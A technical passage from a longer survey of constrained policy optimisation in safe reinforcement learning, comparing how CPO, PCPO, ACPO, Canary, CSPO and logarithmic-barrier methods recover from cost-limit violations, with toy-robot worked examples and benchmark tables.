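Most of the reward loss is avoidable. A step of (−0.16, 0.12) would have the same length as (−0.2, 0) and lower cost by 0.0016, while the effects of its two components on reward would cancel out. The policy would reach the limit after 188 updates instead of 150, without losing any reward. CPO's rule doesn't produce this step because it leaves the reward gradient g out of the recovery step. Projection and newer recovery rules are meant to reduce this loss.

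### Flat and sparse cost gradients

A cost gradient can be small for two reasons, and CPO handles one of them well. When the toy robot takes the shortcut almost every time, its log-odds θ can change a lot with little effect on p, so the ordinary gradient of cost is close to zero. But the KL divergence also changes little with θ, and H⁻¹ compensates by making the step in θ longer. Even from p very close to 1, the robot needs only about 20 full-sized recovery steps to reach p = 0.025.

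The second reason is that behaviour itself has little effect on cost. For example, a robot in the middle of a large hazard zone incurs a cost of 1 per step whichever way it turns, and only a long run of consistent choices would get it out. H⁻¹ can't compensate for this, because the policy has to change a great deal before the cost falls. In the running example, b = (0.01, 0) represents this situation.

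Sparse costs can also make an unsafe policy appear safe. Suppose a robot has a collision in one of every 100 episodes, and the limit is one in 200. A batch of 50 episodes contains no collision about 60% of the time. The estimated cost is then zero, and the estimated cost gradient is also zero unless the cost critic still predicts collisions from earlier batches. The algorithm treats the policy as safe and takes a reward step, which may well make collisions more likely. OmniSafe has a separate branch for this case, which runs plain TRPO if the cost gradient is almost zero and the estimated cost is below the limit. In the other 40% of updates, CPO detects the violation but has only one or two collisions from which to estimate a direction.

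As Achiam and colleagues note, cost shaping smooths out sparse costs, so the algorithm can still learn where the danger is from a batch without a collision.

### Local minima of cost

If the cost gradient is zero while the policy is still over the limit, the recovery step has no direction to follow. The policy may have reached a local minimum, where no small change lowers the cost even though a safe policy exists elsewhere.

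For example, a robot passes two junctions that look identical to it, and it turns left at each with probability p. Two left turns have a cost of 0, two right turns have a cost of 0.4, and one of each has a cost of 1. The expected cost is 0.4(1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p), and it must not exceed 0.2. A robot that always turns left is safe. But if p starts below 0.375, turning left more often raises the expected cost, because it mostly produces mixed turns. Recovery steps that lower the expected cost therefore drive p to zero, where it stays with a cost of 0.4.

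If the robot remembers its first turn, the policy has a separate probability for each situation. After a left turn, a second left turn has a cost of 0 and a right turn has a cost of 1, so recovery makes the second left turn more likely. Once the probability of that second left turn passes 0.6, turning left at the first junction has an average cost below 0.4, and recovery makes the first left turn more likely too, so it no longer gets stuck.

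In a small tabular problem, a policy that visits every state can't be at a local minimum of expected cost unless it already has the lowest expected cost possible. Expected cost is linear over the convex set of occupancy measures, so it falls all the way along a straight line from the current policy's occupancy measure to that of a lowest-cost policy. A table with a separate entry for every state and action can represent every policy on that line. Because the current policy visits every state, a short move along the line is also a small change to the table, so some small change to the table always lowers cost.

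The argument fails if the policy never visits some states. If the robot never turns left at the first junction, it can't discover that a second left turn would be harmless. The argument also fails for a neural network, because the network uses the same weights in every state and may be unable to represent the policies along the line. Two states that the network represents similarly can then behave like the two identical junctions.

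### Limits that no policy can meet

An unattainable limit gives the algorithm much the same signals. In the earlier example of the toy robot with the detour, the cost is 27 + 973p and the limit is 25. CPO pushes p towards zero, so the violation settles at 2. The largest predicted cut in cost also shrinks towards zero, until every update is a recovery step that barely reduces the cost.

For this robot the result is tolerable, because always taking the detour is the safest policy available. But if the policy had a second parameter that raised reward without affecting the constraint, like the one in the running example, a limit too strict by 2 would keep CPO from ever training it.

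This case looks the same as a local minimum in training logs, because in both c stays positive while the largest predicted cut goes to zero. One practical check is to ignore reward and train only to lower cost, from several starting points. If the cost ends above d in every run, the limit is probably unattainable.

A more sensible response would be to relax the limits by the smallest amount that makes them attainable. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) studies contradictory constraints in imitation learning, where a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of from rewards. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual multiplier term. Earlier work had shown that, for convex problems, this method converges to the solution of the relaxed problem,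 called the "closest feasible problem". For the toy robot, this would mean raising the limit from 25 to 27 and then maximising reward.

Andrews and colleagues add a ranking of the constraints, so that the method satisfies the important ones exactly and relaxes only the others. They tested it on a simulated car driving round a track, where a pedestrian sometimes steps out a short distance ahead. One constraint requires the car to brake hard enough to stop in time, and the other caps its total acceleration. If the pedestrian appears late enough, the car can't satisfy both.

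| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 18% |
| Acceleration cap only | 31% |
| Both constraints, ranked equally | 14% |
| Both constraints, pedestrian first | 0% |

When the two constraints were ranked equally, the learned policy violated both slightly, which in this task meant hitting pedestrians. The method's proof assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, and the experiment is a single toy task. Still, the result shows that minimising total violation can be a poor fallback when some violations matter much more than others.

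### Noisy estimates

The earlier examples assumed exact values of c and b. In practice CPO estimates both, and errors in the direction of b slow recovery. The recovery step always has the full length that the trust region allows, however weak or unreliable the gradient is. If the estimate is mostly noise, the update is a full-length step in a mostly random direction.

Noise adds up across a large network. Suppose b has 10,000 components, H is the identity, and the random error in each component is 10% of the length of b. The total error is then about 10 times as long as b, and each recovery step achieves only about a tenth of the cut that an exact gradient would give. With 100 times as much data, the error in each component would fall to 1%, and the step would achieve about 70% of that cut. Flat gradients make this worse, since the true gradient shrinks while the noise may not.

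Overestimating the length of b causes another kind of stall, in which the test never fails but no update reaches the limit. In the original running example, suppose CPO estimates b as (2, 0) when it is really (1, 0). The largest predicted cut is now 0.4, which exceeds the violation of 0.3, so CPO moves the first parameter by −0.15. This step is predicted to remove the whole violation but removes only half, leaving 0.15. The next update halves it again, to 0.075, and so on.

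The sign can also be wrong, so a recovery step may raise the cost when errors are as large as those in Dai and colleagues' simple line task.

### Line searches that reject every step

A line search offers limited protection against noise because it tests the step on the same batch of data that produced it. If noise in the batch makes the step point in the wrong direction, the surrogate cost computed from that batch will usually still fall as predicted, and the search will accept the step.

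The line search rarely rejects every recovery step. Each of OmniSafe's 20 trial lengths is 80% of the previous one, so the shortest is about 1.4% of the original. A step that short barely changes the policy, and the surrogate cost should fall at least slightly. But every trial can still fail if the surrogate is strongly curved or the approximation to H⁻¹b is poor. OmniSafe then sets the step to zero, so the batch leaves the policy unchanged. The next batch may produce an acceptable step, but only because its noise is different.

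Another public library, FSRL, handles the same failure differently. It rescales the step to a length of 1 in raw parameters, then tries 10 lengths by default, down to about 0.134. If it rejects all 10, it does not restore the old parameters, so the last rejected policy becomes the new one.

In the running example, FSRL's search succeeds on the ninth try, with a step of length 0.168. If the policy were twice as sensitive to its parameters, so that H was four times the identity, and the radius was 0.1, all 10 steps tried would be too long and the policy would end up with 1.8 times the permitted divergence. When the search fails, OmniSafe stalls training, whereas FSRL takes a step that has just failed the algorithm's safety check.

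### Cycling between reward and recovery

With exact estimates, the policy in the running example reaches the cost limit d and stays there. Small estimation errors push it slightly over the limit, and the next normal update brings it back, so the cost fluctuates around d. Large swings need an additional cause, such as a test that switches the update directly from ignoring cost to ignoring reward.

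OmniSafe's code can cause this problem because it computes c from the total cost of an episode but b from the average cost advantage per step. With episodes of 1,000 steps, c is about 1,000 times too large relative to b. The code therefore treats almost any violation as too big to repair in one update and almost any margin as too big to use up, so the mixed update at the core of CPO hardly ever runs.

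The toy robot at p = 0.02 has a margin of 5, and the correct test gives a largest possible change of 19.8, so CPO should approach the limit carefully. OmniSafe's version compares the margin of 5 with 0.0198 and takes a plain TRPO step. With perfect estimates and δ = 0.01, the robot's cost over successive updates is approximately:

20, 44, 22, 47, 25, 50, 27, 11, 32, 15

The line search doesn't prevent this, because it makes the same comparison. A margin of 5 allows the average cost per step to rise by 5, even though that average can never exceed 1. Dividing c by the episode length would put the two quantities on the same scale. Without this change, a poor result for "CPO" in this library may partly reflect the implementation rather than the algorithm.

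### Several constraints at once

CPO's normal update can handle any number of constraints, but Achiam and colleagues give a recovery step for only one because their experiments had only one. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extends CPO to teams of agents, each with its own policy and costs. Its recovery step also covers only one constraint per agent.

Repairing one constraint at a time can be slow because the repairs can undo each other. If the running example has a second cost, with gradient (−0.8, 0.6), and both violations are 0.3, a recovery step for the first cost lowers it by 0.2 but raises the second by 0.16. The next step lowers the second cost by 0.2 and raises the first by 0.16. Each pair of updates therefore lowers both costs by only 0.04, and the policy needs about 15 updates to meet both limits. A compromise step of (−0.063, −0.190)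 would lower both costs by 0.063 per update and meet the limits in five.

Such a compromise exists unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, in which case any small step that lowers one cost raises the other. A robot with one limit on its speed and another on how late it arrives might face this conflict. It then needs a ranking like the one Andrews and colleagues use, or its designer has to change a limit.

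### How much stalling occurs in practice

Several causes of stalling were probably present in the 2019 Safety Gym experiments. Ray and colleagues were surprised that CPO performed poorly there compared with Lagrangian methods. The costs came mostly from contact with hazards, the random layouts made estimates noisier, and the runs didn't use cost shaping. Lagrangian methods don't check whether a feasible step exists, and their updates always include the reward gradient. But final costs alone can't show how much of CPO's violation came from infeasible subproblems and how much from updates that seemed admissible but violated the constraint.

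In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), Zhang, Vuong and Ross wrote that CPO's approximations "often result in infeasible updates", which then need recovery steps and sometimes waste samples when the algorithm backtracks. They attributed the problem to errors from sampling, from the linear and quadratic approximations, and from the conjugate gradient method used instead of inverting H.

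Their alternative, FOCOPS, avoids the last two. It first solves the update problem over all possible policies instead of over network weights, which gives an explicit formula:

π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp[(A(s,a) − λA_C(s,a))/η]

As before, λ is the multiplier on the cost constraint and η the multiplier on the distance constraint. The new policy, π*, makes an action more likely if its reward advantage exceeds λ times its cost advantage. FOCOPS then trains the network to match π* by ordinary gradient descent, skipping any state where the policy has already changed by more than δ.

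In theory, this formula has the same limitation as CPO, since its derivation assumes that the current policy is feasible. In practice, computing the exact λ and η takes too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues keep η fixed and adjust λ with the plain Lagrangian rule. FOCOPS can therefore always make an update, even when the policy is far outside the limit, and that update always takes reward into account. However, its multiplier lags, a problem that CPO was designed to avoid. On six simulated walking tasks with a speed limit, run with 10 random seeds, FOCOPS kept approximately to the limit and earned more reward than CPO and two Lagrangian methods on five of the tasks.

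Training that starts from an unsafe policy doesn't always stall. Gu and colleagues began some runs with unsafe policies on simulated robots in which different agents control different body parts, and their multi-agent version of CPO quickly brought costs within the limits. They argue that recovery is easy because the trust region keeps each mistake small. This is a good argument for a policy that has just crossed the limit, but it doesn't apply to one that starts far outside, where a small trust region slows the return. For those policies, the evidence is their experiments, which used five seeds.

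In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that the optimisation problem in CPO and FOCOPS has a solution only if the trust region overlaps the feasible region, and that poor initial policies and approximation errors often leave trust-region methods with infeasible policies during training. To avoid this, their method replaces the constraint with a penalty, so that every policy is an acceptable starting point.

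These arguments address why training stalls but not how often, and a cost curve cannot show the frequency either, because a policy over the limit may or may not have an admissible step. The direct measure would be the share of updates in which c exceeds √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b). Reporting it would take almost no extra work, because OmniSafe and FSRL already log which case of the test applies at each update, although the mismatch between c and b in OmniSafe would need to be fixed first.

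## Projection and newer recovery rules: returning to the limit in fewer steps

CPO's recovery step ignores reward, and the trust region caps its length, so a policy far above the cost limit may need hundreds of updates to return to it. Projection removes this cap. Later rules keep it but change the step's direction, the constraint that recovery targets, or how heavily cost is weighted against reward.

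### A reward step, then a projection

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split each update in two. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes a plain TRPO step for reward, as if there were no constraint. If the result breaks the linearised constraint, PCPO then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies it. With q = gᵀH⁻¹g and r = gᵀH⁻¹b, as in CPO, the whole update is:

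x = √(2δ/q)·H⁻¹g − max(0, [√(2δ/q)·r + c] / (bᵀL⁻¹b))·L⁻¹b

The square bracket is the estimated violation after the reward step. The matrix L determines what "nearest" means. With L = H, distance is measured by KL divergence, and with L = I, it is the ordinary distance between parameters (the L2 norm).

This formula has a solution unless b is zero, so PCPO never has an infeasible subproblem. PCPO applies the trust region only to the reward step, so the projection can move the policy as far as necessary.

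In the running example, δ is 0.02 (a radius of 0.2), b = (1, 0), g = (0.6, 0.8) and the violation is 0.3. The reward step is (0.12, 0.16), which raises the violation to 0.42. The projection then changes the first parameter by −0.42, which removes the entire violation, so the complete update is (−0.30, 0.16). The table compares PCPO with CPO over three updates.

| Update | CPO: step | Violation after | Total change in reward | PCPO: step | Violation after | Total change in reward |
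|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.2, 0) | 0.1 | −0.12 | (−0.3, 0.16) | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | (−0.1, 0.173) | 0 | −0.04 | (0, 0.16) | 0 | +0.08 |
| 3 | (0, 0.2) | 0 | +0.12 | (0, 0.16) | 0 | +0.20 |

PCPO reaches the limit sooner and is ahead on reward throughout. Once both policies are at the limit, though, CPO gains 0.16 per update and PCPO only 0.13. To see why, take the KL version and collect the terms in c:

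x = −(c/v)·H⁻¹b + √(2δ/q)·H⁻¹(g − (r/v)·b), with v = bᵀH⁻¹b

CPO's step has the same two parts, but CPO lengthens the reward part until the whole step reaches the trust region's boundary, whereas PCPO keeps the reward part at the length left after the projection. At the limit, PCPO's reward gain is √(1 − ρ²) times CPO's, where ρ = r/√(qv) measures how closely the reward and cost gradients align. Here ρ is 0.6 and the factor is 0.8. If reward and cost conflict so strongly that ρ is 0.99, the factor drops to 0.14 and PCPO makes very slow progress along the limit.

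### Leaving the trust region

The first PCPO step in the table has a length of 0.34, against a radius of 0.2, and its KL divergence is nearly three times δ. This overshoot is probably harmless. With the flat cost gradient b = (0.01, 0), however, the formula moves the first parameter by −30, which is 150 times the radius. The linear model predicts that this step meets the limit exactly and loses about 18 units of reward, the same total loss that CPO would spread over 150 updates. But CPO would measure the gradients again at each update, while PCPO extrapolates the whole distance from one measurement, which is too far for the linear model to be reliable.

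Such a jump can almost stop the toy robot from exploring. Suppose the robot starts by taking the shortcut on 95% of steps. The violation is 925 and the cost gradient with respect to its log-odds is 47.5, so the projection lowers the log-odds by 19.5. The robot is now safe, but it takes the shortcut less than once in 10 million steps. It would need about 15,000 episodes to take one shortcut, so its data contain no information about how much reward a few shortcuts would add. CPO needs about 20 recovery steps from a similar start, but it keeps exploring during them.

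Yang and colleagues present PCPO's lack of a line search as an advantage because it reduces computation. A line search that also checked the KL divergence would have rejected both of these jumps.

Their theory does reflect the danger. For a feasible policy, PCPO has the same worst-case bound on cost as CPO. For an infeasible one, Yang and colleagues derive:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ + c²/v)·γε/(1 − γ)²

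The extra term c²/v is the squared length of the repair. It makes the permitted excess 1.8 times larger in the running example, and 150 times larger with the flat gradient. The proof for infeasible policies also approximates the KL divergence of the projection with a quadratic, which is accurate only for small violations, so the bound is least reliable for policies far outside the limit.

(Anyone who implements PCPO should take the linearised constraint from the paper's proofs. The version in the main text omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the cost estimate. With γ = 0.995, this makes b 200 times too small and the repair 200 times too long.)

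### KL or L2 distance

When H is the identity, as in the running example, both versions of the projection are the same. They differ when the policy's behaviour is more sensitive to some parameters than to others. Suppose b = (1, 1), the violation is again 0.3, and H weights the first parameter by 100 and the second by 1. The KL version corrects the violation almost entirely by changing the second parameter, giving a divergence of 0.045. The L2 version moves both parameters by −0.15, which changes behaviour far more, giving a divergence of 1.14.

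The KL and L2 versions also generally stop at different policies. The KL version stops at the limit when g is a positive multiple of b, so that no small change can raise reward without also raising cost, which is the usual condition for a constrained optimum. The L2 version stops when H⁻¹g is a multiple of b. In the example with unequal weights, it would stop at a policy with g = (100, 1), because the projection cancels the entire reward step. Yet raising the first parameter and lowering the second by the same amount would increase reward at a rate of 99 and leave cost unchanged.

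The L2 version has one practical advantage in that its projection doesn't depend on an estimate of H⁻¹b. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the L2 version stayed closer to the limit than the KL version, though its reward fluctuated more. They suggest that a poorly estimated H can distort the direction of the KL projection, especially for large networks.

With several constraints, PCPO projects onto each in turn and repeats. In the two-cost example from the discussion of CPO's recovery, each repair partly undoes the other, so every projection leaves the other cost with a violation 80% as large as the one just removed. All these projections can use the same batch of data, whereas CPO needs a new batch for each of its alternating recovery steps. The combined repair has a length of 0.95, nearly five times the radius, so the linear model is again less reliable.

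### Is PCPO really safer than CPO?

Yang and colleagues compared the algorithms on four tasks. Circle and Gather come from the original CPO experiments, and each has a point-mass and an ant version. In Grid, the policy controls the traffic lights in a road network. It earns reward for traffic throughput, and no light may stay red for more than 7 consecutive seconds. In Bottleneck, the policy drives a group of autonomous vehicles through a merge and must not slow human drivers down for more than 10 seconds.

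"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" (PCPO) reports more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and around 15% more reward than earlier methods, averaged over the tasks. The advantage over CPO varies widely by task. PCPO's violation was 85% lower than CPO's in Grid and 5.4 times lower in Bottleneck. At equal reward, its cumulative violation was 15 times lower in Point-Gather and 66 times lower in Point-Circle. Each result comes from five runs.

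These experiments favoured projection because all the algorithms used δ = 0.0001, 100 times smaller than the value in TRPO's locomotion experiments. A smaller δ shortens CPO's recovery steps but has no effect on the length of PCPO's repair. At this setting, CPO would need 22 updates to reach the limit in the running example, and PCPO would still need one. The limit in Grid and Bottleneck was zero, so any cost put the policy over it. This makes the two traffic tasks a good test of recovery, but not of how well a method performs once the policy is safe.

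Later comparisons are less favourable. *CSPO* includes runs of both algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium with δ = 0.01, five seeds and a cost limit of 25:

| Task | CPO: return | CPO: cost | PCPO: return | PCPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 | 19.6 | 1,729 | 18.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 | 18.3 | 4,706 | 14.7 |
| Hopper | 1,639 | 28.1 | 1,113 | 22.5 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 27.1 |

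PCPO's return was between 57% and 88% of CPO's. Its constraint cost was clearly lower on Humanoid and Hopper, but Hopper was the only task where PCPO met the limit and CPO broke it. Slow progress along the limit may explain some of the lost return. Both algorithms ran in the OmniSafe library, whose mismatch between c and b could also have distorted the results. Still, the large safety advantage reported for PCPO in 2020 seems to depend heavily on a tiny trust region.

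### ACPO: mixing the two gradients

A recovery rule can also keep the trust region and use the reward gradient to choose a better direction. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) tries this in an algorithm that maximises long-run average reward per step and limits long-run average cost per step, so events in the distant future count as much as immediate ones. CPO's error bound is useless in this setting because it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. ACPO replaces it with a bound that depends on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades under a given policy.

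If the subproblem is infeasible, ACPO takes the step

x = −√(2δ)·[t·H⁻¹b/√v + (1 − t)·H⁻¹g/√q], with t between 0 and 1

Setting t = 1 gives CPO's recovery step. Smaller values of t are meant to keep the new policy's reward close to the old policy's. But the formula subtracts the reward gradient, so the added term pushes the policy towards lower reward.

With t = 0.75, the step in the running example is (−0.18, −0.04). It cuts cost by 0.18 and reward by 0.14, whereas CPO's step cuts cost by 0.20 and reward by only 0.12. The mixed step is worse on both counts, and this isn't peculiar to the example. In the linear model, the changes are

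cost: −√(2δv)·[t + (1 − t)ρ]
reward: −√(2δq)·[tρ + (1 − t)]

ρ is never greater than 1, so lowering t can't increase the cut in cost and can't reduce the loss of reward. A plus sign in front of the reward term would fit the stated aim much better. With t = 0.625, it would give the step (−0.08, 0.06), which cuts cost and leaves reward unchanged.

The minus sign could help in one situation, when costs are so sparse that the estimate of b is mostly noise. Agnihotri and colleagues note that, in their environments, lowering reward also tends to lower cost. A step down the reward gradient may then be the most dependable way to become safer. If the estimated b were unrelated to the true one, the mixed step in the running example would still achieve about 15% of the largest possible cut in cost, while CPO's step would achieve nothing on average.

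There is no such benefit when the cost gradient is small but accurate. ACPO divides b by its length, so with b = (0.01, 0) the step is still (−0.18, −0.04) and cuts cost by 0.0018. Recovery takes 167 updates instead of CPO's 150 and loses about 23 units of reward instead of 18. ACPO's line search may prevent recovery altogether because, as written, it leaves the policy unchanged unless it finds one that satisfies the estimated constraints, and an infeasible subproblem usually has no such policy.

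Agnihotri and colleagues ran ACPO on the same four tasks as Yang and colleagues, with five runs each and the same δ of 0.0001. In Point-Gather, ACPO earned 52.5% more average reward than CPO and 36.1% more than PCPO. In Ant-Gather, it earned 41.1% more than CPO and 61.5% more than PCPO. PCPO therefore did better than CPO in Point-Gather and worse in Ant-Gather. The recovery rule probably explains little of ACPO's gains, because ACPO trained on the average reward used in the evaluation, while the other two trained on a discounted sum with γ = 0.999.

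Varying t tests the rule directly, but the result is unclear. The paper states in a single sentence that CPO's scheme, t = 1, does not perform best and that t = 0.75 and t = 1 are the best settings.

### Cantelli restoration: when the average is not enough

Recovery also depends on what it is trying to restore. A limit on expected cost permits many bad episodes, provided that good ones balance them. At its best feasible policy, the toy robot has an expected cost of 25 and exceeds 25 in about 45% of episodes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* limits the probability of a bad episode instead:

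P(episode cost > d) ≤ κ

CPO could handle this constraint by assigning a cost of 1 to every episode that exceeds d and 0 to the rest. But with κ = 0.02, a batch of 50 episodes from a policy at the limit contains only one such episode on average, which is very little data for estimating a gradient.

The algorithm, whose name is Canary, uses the mean and variance of episode cost instead, since every episode with a cost contributes to these. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with variance σ² and a mean below d:

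P(episode cost ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + m²), where m = d − J_C(π)

Requiring the right side to be at most κ gives the condition Canary enforces:

B(π) = (1/κ − 1)·σ² − m² ≤ 0, together with J_C(π) ≤ d

With κ = 0.02, the expected cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. For the toy robot, this means an expected cost of 6.8 and a return of 404. The exact probability constraint would allow an expected cost of roughly 17 and a return of about 410, so using the inequality lowers the return by about 6.

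To use CPO's methods, Canary has to write the variance as a sum over steps. If an episode has already accumulated cost y, a step with cost k adds k² + 2yk to the squared total. For instance, an episode with costs of 1, 0 and 1 gives 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, which is 2². The squared total then behaves like any other cost return, provided the state includes y.

At each update, Canary chooses between a normal step and two kinds of recovery:

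| Situation inside the trust region | Update |
|---|---|
| No policy brings the estimated mean down to d | Mean restoration: lower the expected cost as far as possible |
| The mean can reach d, but B cannot reach 0 | Cantelli restoration: lower B as far as possible, with the mean at or below d |
| Both constraints are attainable | Normal update: maximise reward subject to both |

Mean restoration, which is CPO's recovery step, has to take priority because B contains the square of the margin and can therefore fall as a policy moves further over the limit. For the toy robot at p = 0.05, where its cost is 50, a small increase in cost would lower B. The requirement on the mean prevents Canary from raising the cost to reduce B. With δ = 0.01, the robot would use mean restoration at p = 0.10, Cantelli restoration at p = 0.05 and a normal update at p = 0.02. That normal update still lowers p to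 about 0.009, although the cost of 20 at p = 0.02 would already satisfy CPO.

Both kinds of restoration leave out reward and stay inside the trust region, so a small cost gradient is as much of a problem for them as for CPO. With b = (0.01, 0), mean restoration takes the same 150 updates, and Canary may then have to reduce the variance too. Sparse costs also remove Canary's statistical advantage, because the relative error of its estimates depends on the share of episodes that have any cost. If only one episode in 100 has a collision, the other 99 add almost nothing to the estimates.

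*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports results from the second half of training, with κ = 0.02 and 30 seeds. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost for the energy it uses. PointGoal is a version of the Safety-Gymnasium task. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. CVaR-CPO, one of the comparison methods, limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes.

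| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs that met the 2% target | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
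| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary is the most reliable method, or tied for most reliable, in every task, but its return is always lower than CPO's. Surprisingly, in EcoAnt and PointGoal every run settled outside the Cantelli constraint, with B above zero. The policies were still safe in practice because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative. A policy outside the constraint may spend many updates in restoration, which could explain some of the lower return.

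The caution is sometimes needed, however. In EcoAnt, the mean cost typically ended 6.1 standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a bell curve, about one episode in a billion would exceed the limit, but the true rate was around two million times higher because the costs have a heavy tail. The toy robot's costs don't have one, so the inequality looks overly cautious there.

### CSPO: a correction scaled by distance

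CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimisation) adds a second correction to the Lagrangian method. This correction takes effect as soon as the policy crosses the limit, before the multiplier has had time to grow.

The size of this correction comes from geometry. In ordinary parameter distance, the shortest step from an infeasible policy to the linearised boundary is −(c/‖b‖²)·b, with a length of c/‖b‖. This is PCPO's L2 projection without the reward step. Because gradients are noisy, CSPO aims to cover only a fraction α of the distance, and it doesn't take the step directly. Instead, it adds a squared penalty to the objective with a weight of 1/‖b‖², and the slope of this penalty at the current policy equals the desired correction. The effect is to raise the multiplier to

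λ + α·c/‖b‖² whenever c > 0

The addition falls to zero at the limit, so it does not move the constrained optimum. It is small when the cost gradient is steep, which helps avoid overshooting.

In the running example, the extra multiplier can be too small. With α = 0.85 and λ still at zero, it is 0.255. The policy needs a multiplier above 0.6 before cost starts to fall, so the violation keeps growing until λ supplies the remaining 0.345. CSPO's guarantee that a small enough step lowers cost has the same gap, because it holds only when the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/α.

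With b = (0.01, 0), the extra multiplier rises to 2,550, and cost influences the update about 25 times as strongly as reward. CSPO doesn't take a step of 30 units as PCPO would, because it trains with PPO's clipped objective and stops an update when the KL divergence passes 0.02. The stronger correction ensures that the policy moves toward the limit, in nearly the same direction as CPO's recovery step, but it doesn't shorten the distance, and a step of length 0.2 still cuts cost by only 0.002.

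CSPO caps the weight 1/‖b‖² and averages it over recent updates to prevent extreme values. The cap also limits how strong the correction can get. If it were 100, the extra multiplier with the flat gradient would be 25.5, and cost would influence the update only a quarter as strongly as reward. The cap may apply often, because CSPO's pseudocode computes the weight from the gradient of the average cost advantage, without the factor 1/(1 − γ) that the penalty includes. At γ = 0.99, the uncapped weight is then 10,000 times larger than the formula gives.

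### Measuring a recovery

Final cost can't show how a policy behaved after crossing the limit. *CSPO* introduces three measures for this purpose:

- Time to safety: the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit.
- Reward preservation: the return after recovery divided by the return before it.
- Violation frequency: the share of epochs with an average cost above the limit, counted after the first 30% of training.

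The comparison covered nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. Each run lasted 500 epochs of 20,000 environment steps. APPO, one of the baselines, combines a Lagrange multiplier with a squared penalty whose weight doesn't depend on b. The table gives the time to safety, in epochs, for five of the tasks.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
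| CarButton | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 26.3 | 9.3 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 9.5 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, by factors of 1.4 to 8.9. The comparison with APPO is a better test of whether scaling by distance matters, and there CSPO was faster on six tasks and slower on three. So most of the improvement over PPO-Lagrangian seems to come from having an immediate penalty at all, with scaling adding a modest and less consistent gain.

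A separate analysis of CSPO's violations does fit the theory. In Humanoid, CSPO recovered from the flattest 30% of violations in 2.3 epochs and from the steepest 30% in 6.2, and Ant and HalfCheetah showed the same pattern. But there was no similar breakdown for APPO. CSPO may also have recovered faster from the flat violations only because they were smaller.

CSPO also had the highest return of any method that stayed within the limit on all four navigation tasks, sometimes by a small margin (23.8 against APPO's 23.1 on PointGoal). On HalfCheetah, however, FOCOPS stayed within the limit and had a higher return than CSPO (2,871 against 2,008). These results used α = 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. A rule that sets α automatically from the size of the violation gave similar safety but no consistent gain in reward.

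Faster recovery doesn't necessarily mean fewer violations. CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian each recorded about 122 violations on Ant. This must be a count of unsafe epochs, because 122 separate periods of violation lasting 14 epochs each wouldn't fit into a 500-epoch run. CSPO evidently exceeded the limit more often than PPO-Lagrangian but returned to it sooner each time.

Reward preservation did not distinguish the methods well. It was within 2% of 1 for both CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian on five of the nine tasks, which suggests that most of these recoveries were from slight violations. It also becomes unstable when returns are close to zero, as they were on CarButton. Violation frequency excludes the first 30% of training, when a randomly initialised policy has to reach the limit for the first time.

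## Interior-point methods: keeping the policy inside with a logarithmic barrier

An interior-point method is designed to keep a policy from crossing its cost limit, whereas CPO's recovery step and the later repair rules act after the policy has crossed it. The method starts with a policy inside the feasible set and adds to the objective a term that falls without bound as the policy approaches the limit.

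### The barrier and the central path

Ideally, the extra term would be zero for every feasible policy and minus infinity for every other. Gradient methods can't use such a function, because it is flat everywhere inside the feasible set and gives no warning that the edge is near. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, approximate it with a smooth function, the logarithmic barrier. With one cost limit, the objective becomes:

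J(π) + (1/t)·log m, with m = d − J_C(π)

The parameter t > 0 controls how closely the barrier approximates the ideal. When t is large, the barrier has little effect until the margin m is tiny, then drops steeply.

The gradient of this objective is g − b/(t·m), which is the gradient of a Lagrangian with the multiplier λ = 1/(t·m). This multiplier depends only on the current margin, so it does not lag as a Lagrangian method's multiplier does. In the toy robot example with the clean detour, each extra unit of cost brings 0.6 units of reward, so p rises when the multiplier is below 0.6 and falls when it is above. With t = 1, the margin at p = 0.02 is 5 and the multiplier is 0.2, so p rises. At a margin of 1 the multiplier is 1, so p falls. p stops changing at a margin of 1.67, where the expected cost is 23.3 and the return is 414, one less than the constrained optimum of 415.

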